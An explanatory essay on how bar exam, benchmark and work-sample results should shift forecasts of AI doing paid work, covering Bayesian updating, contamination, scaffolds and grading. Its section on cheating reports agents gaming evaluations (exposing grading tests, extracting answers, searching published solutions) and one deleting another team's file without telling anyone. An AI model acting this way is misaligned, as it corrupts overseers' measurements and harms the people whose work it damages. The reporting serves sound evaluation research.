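# How exam and benchmark results should update forecasts of AI capability in economic tasks

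## What is being forecast, and what counts as evidence

A forecast of AI capability in economic tasks estimates the probability that an AI system can do a given piece of paid work, now or by a stated date. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks and from exams written for people, such as the bar exam and medical licensing exams. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. AI systems have scored well on both exams and benchmarks for several years, while the occupations that require these exams have changed much more slowly.

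OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023, and its successors are far stronger. Yet US legal services employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, roughly 20,800 more than a year earlier (Mehta, 2026, *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*). Employment in the sector reached a record high that October (Law360, *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*). Similarly, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton declared radiologists obsolete about ten years ago, but demand for them is now growing fast and their average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

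A high test score can be accurate even when the payroll grows, because the score was usually a prediction about something much narrower than that. So a forecaster first has to decide what the forecast is about.

### Five claims that people run together

"AI can do legal work" can mean at least five things: that AI can do some legal task once, that it does the task reliably, that it completes a whole project, that it saves a lawyer time, or that enough firms use it to change how many lawyers have jobs.

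Doing a task once is the weakest of these claims, since it requires only that some attempt, under some conditions, produced acceptable work. Reliability requires acceptable work on nearly every attempt, which can be much harder. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had AI agents run a simulated vending machine business. (An agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools to finish a task; the software, tools and instructions wrapped around the model are its scaffold.) The individual steps, such as ordering stock, setting a price and paying the daily fee, were easy, but a run could last more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Two models of that time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that broke down. Those models are long out of date, but small error rates still compound over many steps.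 If a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

A whole project also involves finding out what the client wants, collecting the material and deciding what matters, which a list of separate tasks leaves out. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested leading models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every output. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models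 under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capability, met the employee standard. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar but tentative result for research projects, and the researchers want to try larger samples and better scaffolds.

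A separate claim is that AI saves workers time. A lawyer may gain hours each week from a tool that could never finish a case alone. Capable tools also sometimes fail to save time, because prompting them, checking their output and fixing their errors can take at least as long as doing the work by hand. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News for *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they must track down every detection and decide whether it is real. The claim about saving time probably matters most for now, because people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

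Adoption, the last claim, depends on employers and clients as much as on AI. Its effect on employment could go either way, since cheaper legal work could mean fewer lawyers per case or more cases. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that legal occupations will grow about as fast as the average occupation from 2025 to 2035. This projection assumes that technology will progress in line with past experience, so it is not an independent finding that AI will change little. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau explains that it makes this assumption partly because employers need time to work out how to use new technology, and that it departs from it only on convincing evidence. It lists legal services among the areas where it expects AI to have the most effect, and it accepts that progress could now be faster than in the past.

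### One exam result, five answers

Lawyers are a convenient case because the US government describes their work in detail. O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, lists them under the code 23-1011.00. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts their jobs under the same code (864,800 in 2024), so a forecaster can connect a claim about tasks to a number of workers. According to the Bureau, lawyers advise and represent clients, deal with judges and colleagues, research and interpret the law, present facts, and prepare documents such as contracts and wills. Suppose the only thing known about a model is that it passes the bar exam.

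| Claim | What it would mean for a lawyer's work | What the pass adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does a task once | The model gives a sound written answer to some question of law | A great deal, since the exam consists of such questions |
| Does it reliably | It gives sound answers on nearly every file in a year's work | Something: a high score limits the error rate on exam-like questions, but real files are longer and less tidy |
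| Does a whole project | It takes a contract dispute from the first client meeting to a settlement | Little: the exam has no client, opponent or judge |
| Saves time | A lawyer who uses it finishes a will sooner, with checking included | Little: the answer depends mostly on how long the checking takes |
| Changes employment | Law firms hire noticeably more or fewer lawyers | Very little: prices, rules and demand for legal work come in between |

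Even for people, passing the bar exam is only part of the evidence that regulators and employers want. Most states also require a law degree and a finding that the applicant has the character to represent others, and newly hired lawyers usually start on teams with more experienced ones.

### The kinds of evidence

Forecasters want to know about an ability, which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a construct, a social science term for a theoretical quantity that researchers infer from indicators such as test answers, rather than measure directly as they would a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks construct validity into parts, two of which matter most here. Content validity concerns whether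 the test covers all the important aspects of the ability, and predictive validity concerns whether scores forecast later performance. A bar exam could cover legal knowledge well and still have poor content validity as a test of lawyering.

The available evidence runs from exams, the furthest from paid work, to results from work itself.

Exams are the easiest evidence to obtain, because someone else has already written the questions, marking scheme and pass mark, and there are years of human results to compare against. But they leave out nearly everything that surrounds the questions in practice. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an essay by the school assessment company No More Marking from the early days of ChatGPT, quotes the Harvard testing expert Daniel Koretz, who says that scores reflect a small sample of behavior and are valuable only to the extent that they support conclusions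 about a larger domain. If the test-taker saw the exam questions the night before, even a high score would not support such a conclusion.

Academic benchmarks cost more, since researchers must write the tasks and pay to run the models. They can be far harder than any exam and can cover abilities that no profession examines. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why progress on benchmarks nonetheless outpaces economic impact. Designers often build them to distinguish new AI systems from older ones, without comparing either to a human worker. Designers also favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmark. Headline scores usually leave out price as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, so the performance an employer can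 buy for a fixed sum has improved less than the headline scores have. It also finds that the price of reaching any fixed score has fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year, so performance that is now too expensive to use at work may soon become affordable.

A work-sample benchmark uses tasks taken from or modeled on paid work, and people judge the output as a work product. The best-known example is the Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. AI agents attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The original projects were worth over $140,000, according to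 United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, and paying the evaluators adds to the expense. Such a benchmark leaves out much salaried work, because that work is never defined clearly enough to hand to a stranger over the internet.

In an informal trial, a worker gives an AI system some of their own tasks and decides whether the results are usable. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, did this in *How close is AI to taking my job*. He counted a task as complete only if the output was good enough to use in practice, and the AI failed every one. A trial like this takes a few days of one person's time. It resembles the job more closely than a public benchmark does, because the tasks, context and standard are the worker's own. But the sample is tiny, and the worker knows which output came from the AI and may have a stake in the result.

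Field evidence comes from AI in real use by real workers, clients or patients. No More Marking argues for something close to this. Employers put new staff on probation because no test fully predicts performance, and the company suggests they could do the same with AI. Its own example is a tool that detects when a teacher has accidentally uploaded a blank page, which it does faster and more accurately than people. Epoch AI points to a more ambitious example, Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Field evidence is slow and expensive to collect, and it requires a willing employer. By the time a careful study appears, the models it covers may be two generations old. When the outcome is employment, as in payroll records, researchers must also separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects hiring.

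Evidence that closely resembles the job can still be weak. Results on three tasks from one person's work can mislead a forecaster more than results on a thousand good test questions. Forecasters need a common scale to weigh such different kinds of evidence against each other.

### How much a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule provides one. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 10% forecast corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

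posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

A forecaster might give a 10% probability to the claim that a certain agent can draft wills reliably enough for a small law firm to use. The agent then passes a work-sample test. The forecaster thinks an agent good enough for the firm would pass this test 60% of the time, and one that isn't would pass 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 1:3, and the forecast rises to 25%. These numbers are invented, and in practice the two pass rates are the hard part to estimate, but writing them down lets others dispute them.

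If the result was likely whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is close to 1 and the forecast should barely move. Suppose the same agent passes the bar exam. By late 2026 a forecaster would expect almost any leading model to pass, perhaps with 95% probability if the agent can handle the firm's wills and 90% if it cannot. The ratio is about 1.06, so the forecast rises only from 10% to 10.5%. A fail would be more informative because it has a 5% probability if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The ratio is then one half, and the forecast drops to about 5%.

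AI optimists complain that sceptics move the goalposts by dismissing each test as trivial once a model passes it. No More Marking has some sympathy with this complaint, but replies that it holds AI to the same standard as any human candidate, and that by this standard exam passes are "essentially meaningless". That goes too far, because a pass carries no information only if it was equally likely whether the claim being tested was true or false. Both sides could avoid much of the argument by stating, before the result, how likely they think a pass is in each case. A sceptic who had said that a system without legal ability was very unlikely to pass a law exam would then have to greatly raise their estimate of its legal ability, but might barely change their forecast of lawyer employment.

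Epoch AI notes that benchmark scores correlate strongly with each other, even across subjects that seem unrelated. After a model does well on one test, a good score on the next is partly expected, so a forecaster who multiplies in a full likelihood ratio for each will end up far too confident. The evidence is also weaker if a model can score well without the ability, for example because the test questions were in its training data, since this makes a pass more likely when the claim is false.

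## Checking that the score means what it seems to mean

A forecaster has to know how a score was produced before assigning it a likelihood ratio. GPT-4's bar exam result is old, but few results have been checked as thoroughly.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer exercises based on supplied documents. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. The usual pass mark is 270.

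The percentile drew the most attention, but it was hard to verify. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a possible source in a draft paper by the people who ran the simulated exam. A footnote in that draft mentions a percentile chart available online. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for a similar exam of its own. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

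But February test-takers are a weak comparison group, because most of them are retaking the exam after failing it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. In February 2023, 35% of the repeaters passed, compared with 62% of the first-timers. The median February score on the Illinois charts was about 264, compared with 282 in July, so the typical February candidate would have missed the usual pass mark.

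On the latest July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile. July groups include repeaters too (about 23% nationally), so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time takers alone. The examiners publish the first-timers' average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, and they scale the written half to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

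σ = (x − μ) / z

Here σ is the standard deviation, x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark, worked out from the share of people who fail. The average and standard deviation can then be used to convert any score to a percentile. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270 and recalculated the percentile.

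| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez gives both figures for the whole exam in the last row. A rough check supports the lower one. The 62nd percentile implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, which would put about 30% of first-timers below 270. Excluding that 30%, GPT-4 beats (62 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 46%, of the rest.

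The written half most resembles legal work, and GPT-4 did worst on it. The written score is also the less certain of the two. As Martínez explains, the graders were lawyers but reported no training in marking bar exams. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide, and at first they knew which answers came from the AI. A written score nine points lower would fall below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

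The finding that GPT-4 passed is much more reliable, since the graders would have to be wrong by 28 points to overturn it. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is also well supported, because GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers. Candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a rank among people who passed is a weaker measure of legal skill than it seems. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore have accepted that GPT-4 passed while ignoring the claim that it scored in the top 10%.

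Current claims that a model beats people need the same check, and sometimes the comparison group is strong. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Its makers tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it. The baseline therefore excludes everyone who got stuck. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

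### Contamination

GPT-4 was trained on so much legal text that a closed-book law exam was in effect open-book for it. That is an advantage over human candidates, but it isn't contamination, which means the test questions or close copies were in the training data. A contaminated score overstates ability because the model can recall an answer it could not have worked out.

Repeating the test does not reveal whether the model had memorized the questions. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, the model got 75.6% of questions right, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But both tests used official questions that the examiners had already released, so memorization would have raised both scores equally.

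The direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the test questions, but outsiders can rarely do this. They can instead compare a model's scores on public and private questions, or on questions written before and after its training data ends. A much lower score on the private or newer questions suggests contamination, if the two sets are equally hard.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the benchmark's official setup, the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the benchmark itself. The lower score presumably comes from the non-public games that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard. The drop of about two fifths could be due to the model's familiarity with the public games or to those games being easier, and these two scores aren't enough to distinguish the explanations.

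There is no standard discount for contamination, but a forecaster can work out how bad it could be. Suppose a share c of the questions leaked and the model gets all of those right. If its overall score is s, its score on the fresh questions is:

(s − c) / (1 − c)

If 30% of the questions had leaked and a model answered all of those correctly, an overall score of 80% would mean a score of about 71% on the fresh questions. A leak of that size would matter a great deal when comparing two models a few points apart, but less when judging whether a model can answer such questions at all.

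The best protection against contamination is to keep the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers report top scores only on unpublished question sets. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score on the private version of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of visual puzzles, still rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain this rise, so a forecaster who attributes every high score to contamination will often be wrong.

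### Elicitation and scaffold

Some faults in a test make a model look worse than it is. One is poor elicitation, which means that too little effort went into getting the model's best performance. The test can then miss an ability that the model has.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize (cited in Mowshowitz 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The same model scored differently on the same benchmark because of the scaffold.

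OpenAI had investigated this effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning from move to move and one that summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The new score was not far below that of the average human tester, which OpenAI estimates at 48%.

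OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it never fell below 96.7%, and the best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard setup. ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model. It regards the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies, and the adapted setup as a measure of what a model can do with its developer's own features. The adapted result is usually the relevant one for economic forecasts, because an employer who buys the product also gets those features.

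Elicitation can also go beyond what most users would do. Martínez tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. It got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer, and 79.5% when given a detailed prompt with sample questions, answers and explanations. Among people who passed the exam, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half. A law firm with a good engineering team might get the higher score, while a solo lawyer typing questions into a chat window would probably get closer to the lower one.

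Weak elicitation mostly affects how to read a failure, because failing a test with a poor setup is weaker evidence that the system lacks the ability. In the earlier example, the agent that drafts wills has a 60% chance of passing if it is good enough and a 20% chance if it isn't, so a fail has a likelihood ratio of 40/80 and lowers the forecast from 10% to about 5%. If a poor scaffold cuts those pass rates to 30% and 15%, the ratio becomes 70/85, and a fail lowers the forecast only to about 8%.

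### Cheating

Agents can also pass a test by breaking its rules. Unlike training-data contamination, this happens during the test, and agents with more tools have more ways to do it. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real setting the test imitates. One of its examples comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs that developers have since fixed. An agent with internet access may be able to look up the fix.

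Cheating can change a result beyond recognition. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of a skilled person's time) that the model completes half the time. In one task the model hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

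| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, can understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

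*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the honest pass rate was 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. The models cheated by searching the web for published solutions or reading the answers from files in the test system. The strictest prompt against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

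Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier NIST finding of cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the hacking benchmark Cybench. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while Dreadnode's is a share of successful attempts, so the true gap is smaller than it looks. Another audit that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts, still less than a tenth of Dreadnode's figure. Cheating rates evidently vary so much between tests that a forecaster cannot apply one test's rate to another.

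Cheating rates also vary between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. If nobody has checked an agent benchmark for cheating, a high score from Gemini 3.8 Flash deserves much more suspicion than one from GPT-6.2 Astra.

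Some of this behavior would do damage in a real job. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An employer would care about that even if the score was right, so frequent cheating should lower forecasts of how reliably the agent would work, as well as the weight given to the test.

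Published rates of cheating are usually minimums. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the record of each test and flag actions that break the rules. Its researchers refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating that people had identified. They still treat the results as minimums because the monitor may miss cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its own figures.

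In the wills example, suppose an agent that isn't good enough can cheat on the test, which raises its chance of passing from 20% to 40%. The likelihood ratio for a pass then falls from 3 to 1.5, and a pass raises the forecast from 10% to about 14%, instead of 25%.

### Grading

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but most paid work produces documents, designs or code, whose quality someone has to judge. Human graders are slow and expensive, and the GPT-4 essays show that a score can be doubtful even when qualified lawyers do the grading, if they have no marking guide. Many benchmarks therefore use a language model or automatic tests to grade the work, although code that passes its tests may still be unusable.

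An automated grader makes two kinds of error: it rejects some good work and accepts some bad work. If p is the true share of acceptable outputs, a the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and b the share of bad outputs that it accepts, then:

measured score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

If a grader accepted 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, a model whose work is good 30% of the time would score 41%, and one whose work is good 90% of the time would score 83%. The grader would overstate the weaker model's performance, understate the stronger one's, and shrink the gap between them from 60 percentage points to 42.

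The formula treats b as fixed, but a model may be good at producing bad work that graders like. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is compatible with the model's low cheating rate, since an agent can obey every rule and still tailor its work to the grader. A forecaster should check whether relevant experts graded a sample of the same outputs and mostly agreed with the automated grader.

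Faulty answer keys usually lower scores. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95%, and a forecaster might mistake the missing 5% for a limit of AI. The effect is greatest near the top of the scale, where faulty questions account for most of a strong model's apparent errors. A score well above 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce some of the key's mistakes, perhaps from memory.

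Having people attempt the questions independently can reveal such faults. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the organizers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the original ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved them all. That is good evidence that the puzzles can be solved and that the answer key is right. Such evidence is much harder to get for questions that only a few specialists can answer.

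### A checklist

| Fault | Effect on the forecast | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak human comparison group | Too high | Who the people were, and whether they had failed before |
| Contamination | Too high | Scores on private or newer questions of equal difficulty |
| Weak elicitation or a poor scaffold | Too low | Whether the setup matches the product that employers would use |
| Prompts or scaffold tuned to the test | Too high for ordinary users | Whether a typical user would go to the same trouble |
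| Cheating counted as success | Too high | Whether anyone read the records of the runs, and the score without cheated passes |
| Cheating counted as failure | Possibly too low | Whether the model can do the task when cheating is impossible |
| Grader accepts bad work | Too high, most of all for weak models | Expert marks on a sample of the same outputs |
| Grader rejects good work, or the answer key is wrong | Too low, most of all for strong models | Whether people working independently reach the same answers |

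## Why exam scores predict job performance in people, and what changes for AI

Even an accurate score helps a forecaster only if it predicts how well the candidate will do the work. People's test scores do predict this, although less well than psychologists used to think. But they do so largely because of other things that are usually true of people who score well, which may not be true of an AI system.

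### Tests and job performance

Psychologists usually measure how well a test predicts job performance by correlating people's scores with a measure of their performance, such as a manager's rating. A correlation of 0 means scores predict nothing, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized decades of studies and estimated the correlation for tests of general cognitive ability at 0.51. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

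They did so because of range restriction. Employers only see how well people work after hiring them. If they hired people for their test scores, all their employees scored well, and scores correlate less with performance among those employees than they would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on a test, the spread of scores shrinks by about 40%, and the adjustment raises the correlation by 67%. Earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to all the studies, but the people tested in about 80% of the studies were existing employees, whom employers had usually hired on some other basis. Their scores were nearly as spread out as those of applicants, so an adjustment of less than 10% would usually have been enough.

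Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare the old and new estimates:

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A newer analysis of 113 studies from this century puts the correlation between cognitive test scores and job performance at only 0.23. The studies behind the 1998 figure of 0.51 are all at least 50 years old and came mostly from manufacturing, and work now depends more on teamwork. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older adjustments and denies that the true figure is much lower than 0.51. Even if 0.31 is the right average, the correlation varies a lot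 between settings, with the middle 80% falling between roughly 0.13 and 0.49.

### Regression to the mean

A correlation converts a test score into an expected level of job performance. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then:

expected job performance = correlation × test score

Someone at the 90th percentile on a cognitive test is 1.28 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.31, their expected job performance is 0.31 × 1.28, or about 0.40 standard deviations above average, which is the 65th percentile. Expected performance is closer to average than the score because part of any very high score comes from luck or from abilities that don't matter much in the job, an effect called regression to the mean.

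| Correlation | Expected job percentile of someone at the 90th percentile on the test |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 62nd |
| 0.31 | 65th |
| 0.40 | 70th |
| 0.51 | 74th |

The guess is also very uncertain. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for just under 10% of the variation in performance (0.31 squared). If scores and performance follow normal distributions, someone who scores at the 90th percentile has about a one in three chance of performing below average and about an 18% chance of performing in the top tenth. An employer hiring hundreds of people can still gain a lot from a test like this, because small improvements in each choice add up, but a forecaster with a single candidate gains much less.

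### Doctors and lawyers

Licensing exams are closer to job knowledge tests than to general cognitive tests. The best evidence that they predict the quality of professional work comes from medicine. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through about 455,000 hospitalizations. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die and 9.3% less likely to return to the hospital within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. The ratings supervisors gave the same doctors at the end of residency predicted neither outcome.

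The effect is small in absolute terms. About 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction means roughly three fewer deaths per thousand hospitalizations. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher on the US medical licensing exams was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient would die in the hospital. Only about 5% of the variation in mortality was between doctors, so no exam for doctors could have predicted much of it. The researchers worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which has an interest in showing that the exams work, but their result is close to an earlier study's result from the same data.

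The evidence for the bar exam is weaker. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, found that California lawyers with lower bar scores were more likely to face professional discipline during their careers. But discipline is a crude measure of quality, since US authorities disciplined only about one lawyer in 400 in 2019. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (2021) uses a rule change as a natural experiment. Until the 1980s, four states let graduates of some law schools practice without passing the exam. In their first decade of practice, these lawyers received public sanctions at about the same rate as those who had passed.

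In Nevada, supervisors, peers and judges rated the work of several hundred new lawyers. For each additional standard deviation in bar exam score, supervisors rated lawyers about 0.1 points higher on a five-point scale and judges rated them about 0.2 points higher. Peers' ratings did not differ by bar score. The state has since approved a new licensing exam that includes supervised work with clients (Weatherford, 2025, *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*).

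The bar exam may add so little to predictions of job performance because nearly everyone who takes it has already finished law school. These studies compare law graduates, most of whom passed the exam, so they cannot show how badly someone with no legal training would do as a lawyer.

### Abilities that come bundled in people

Human abilities tend to be correlated, so exams predict performance even on tasks they don't test. In Schmidt and Hunter's data, cognitive ability correlated at 0.48 with job knowledge, 0.38 with performance on work samples and 0.30 with performance in structured interviews. A new lawyer who passed the bar exam has usually spent three years meeting deadlines, following instructions and working with other people. The exam doesn't directly test these skills, but an employer can reasonably assume the lawyer has most of them.

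Even in people, different abilities are linked fairly loosely. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a review of work-sample testing, notes that performance on one task predicts performance on another only weakly. This is one reason the correlations in the table are far below 1.

For AI, the bundle may be missing altogether. With a correlation of 0.31, the formula above turns GPT-4's claimed 90th percentile on the bar exam into a prediction that it would be a better lawyer than 65% of its human competitors. This makes no sense for a system that in 2023 could not have managed a case or appeared in court. The formula moves a high score toward the average of the candidate's group. For a law graduate, that is the average new lawyer, who can already do most of what the job requires. Nobody knows the corresponding average for AI systems, and it could be far lower. Forecasters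 have to estimate it from AI's record in real work.

### The case against exams for AI

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written for AI Snake Oil soon after GPT-4's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument against reading professional exams this way. They first raise contamination, noting that GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. They then argue that the problem would remain even if no exam question had leaked, because memorization is a matter of degree. Bar exam questions resemble each other much more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model that has read thousands of them can answer a new one with fairly shallow reasoning. A human candidate can't memorize nearly as much and has to develop deeper skills that are also useful in practice.

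Narayanan and Kapoor's last point is that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test. The exams therefore "overemphasize precisely the thing that language models are good at".

The argument about shallow reasoning is weaker now than it was in 2023. One piece of evidence was that GPT-3.5 got an MBA question wrong after small changes to the details, but a reader who tried the question on GPT-4 reported a correct answer every time. Later models have also done very well on secret puzzles, such as those in ARC-AGI-2, where memorized examples help much less. But *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports that even the best models' scores still dropped when researchers altered exam questions in ways that should not have affected a model with a solid understanding. The point about content,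 which doesn't depend on memorization, has held up better.

A 1988 observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec suggests that exams are likely to miss skills people find effortless. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and movement skills of a one-year-old. He argued that people perceive and move without effort because evolution has refined these skills over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult.

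Moravec's paradox matters for exams because exam writers usually leave out questions that every candidate would get right, since these can't separate strong candidates from weak ones. Exams therefore test few of the things that nearly everyone finds easy, and an AI system might fail unexpectedly at those things. For example, no bar exam checks whether a candidate who deleted a colleague's file would tell the colleague, and an AI agent failed to do so in one of Gray Swan's tests. The paradox is a reason to test whether an AI system can do the easy parts of a job instead of assuming it can, although it does not identify which easy tasks a given system will fail, and AI can now do many things that were out of reach in 1988.

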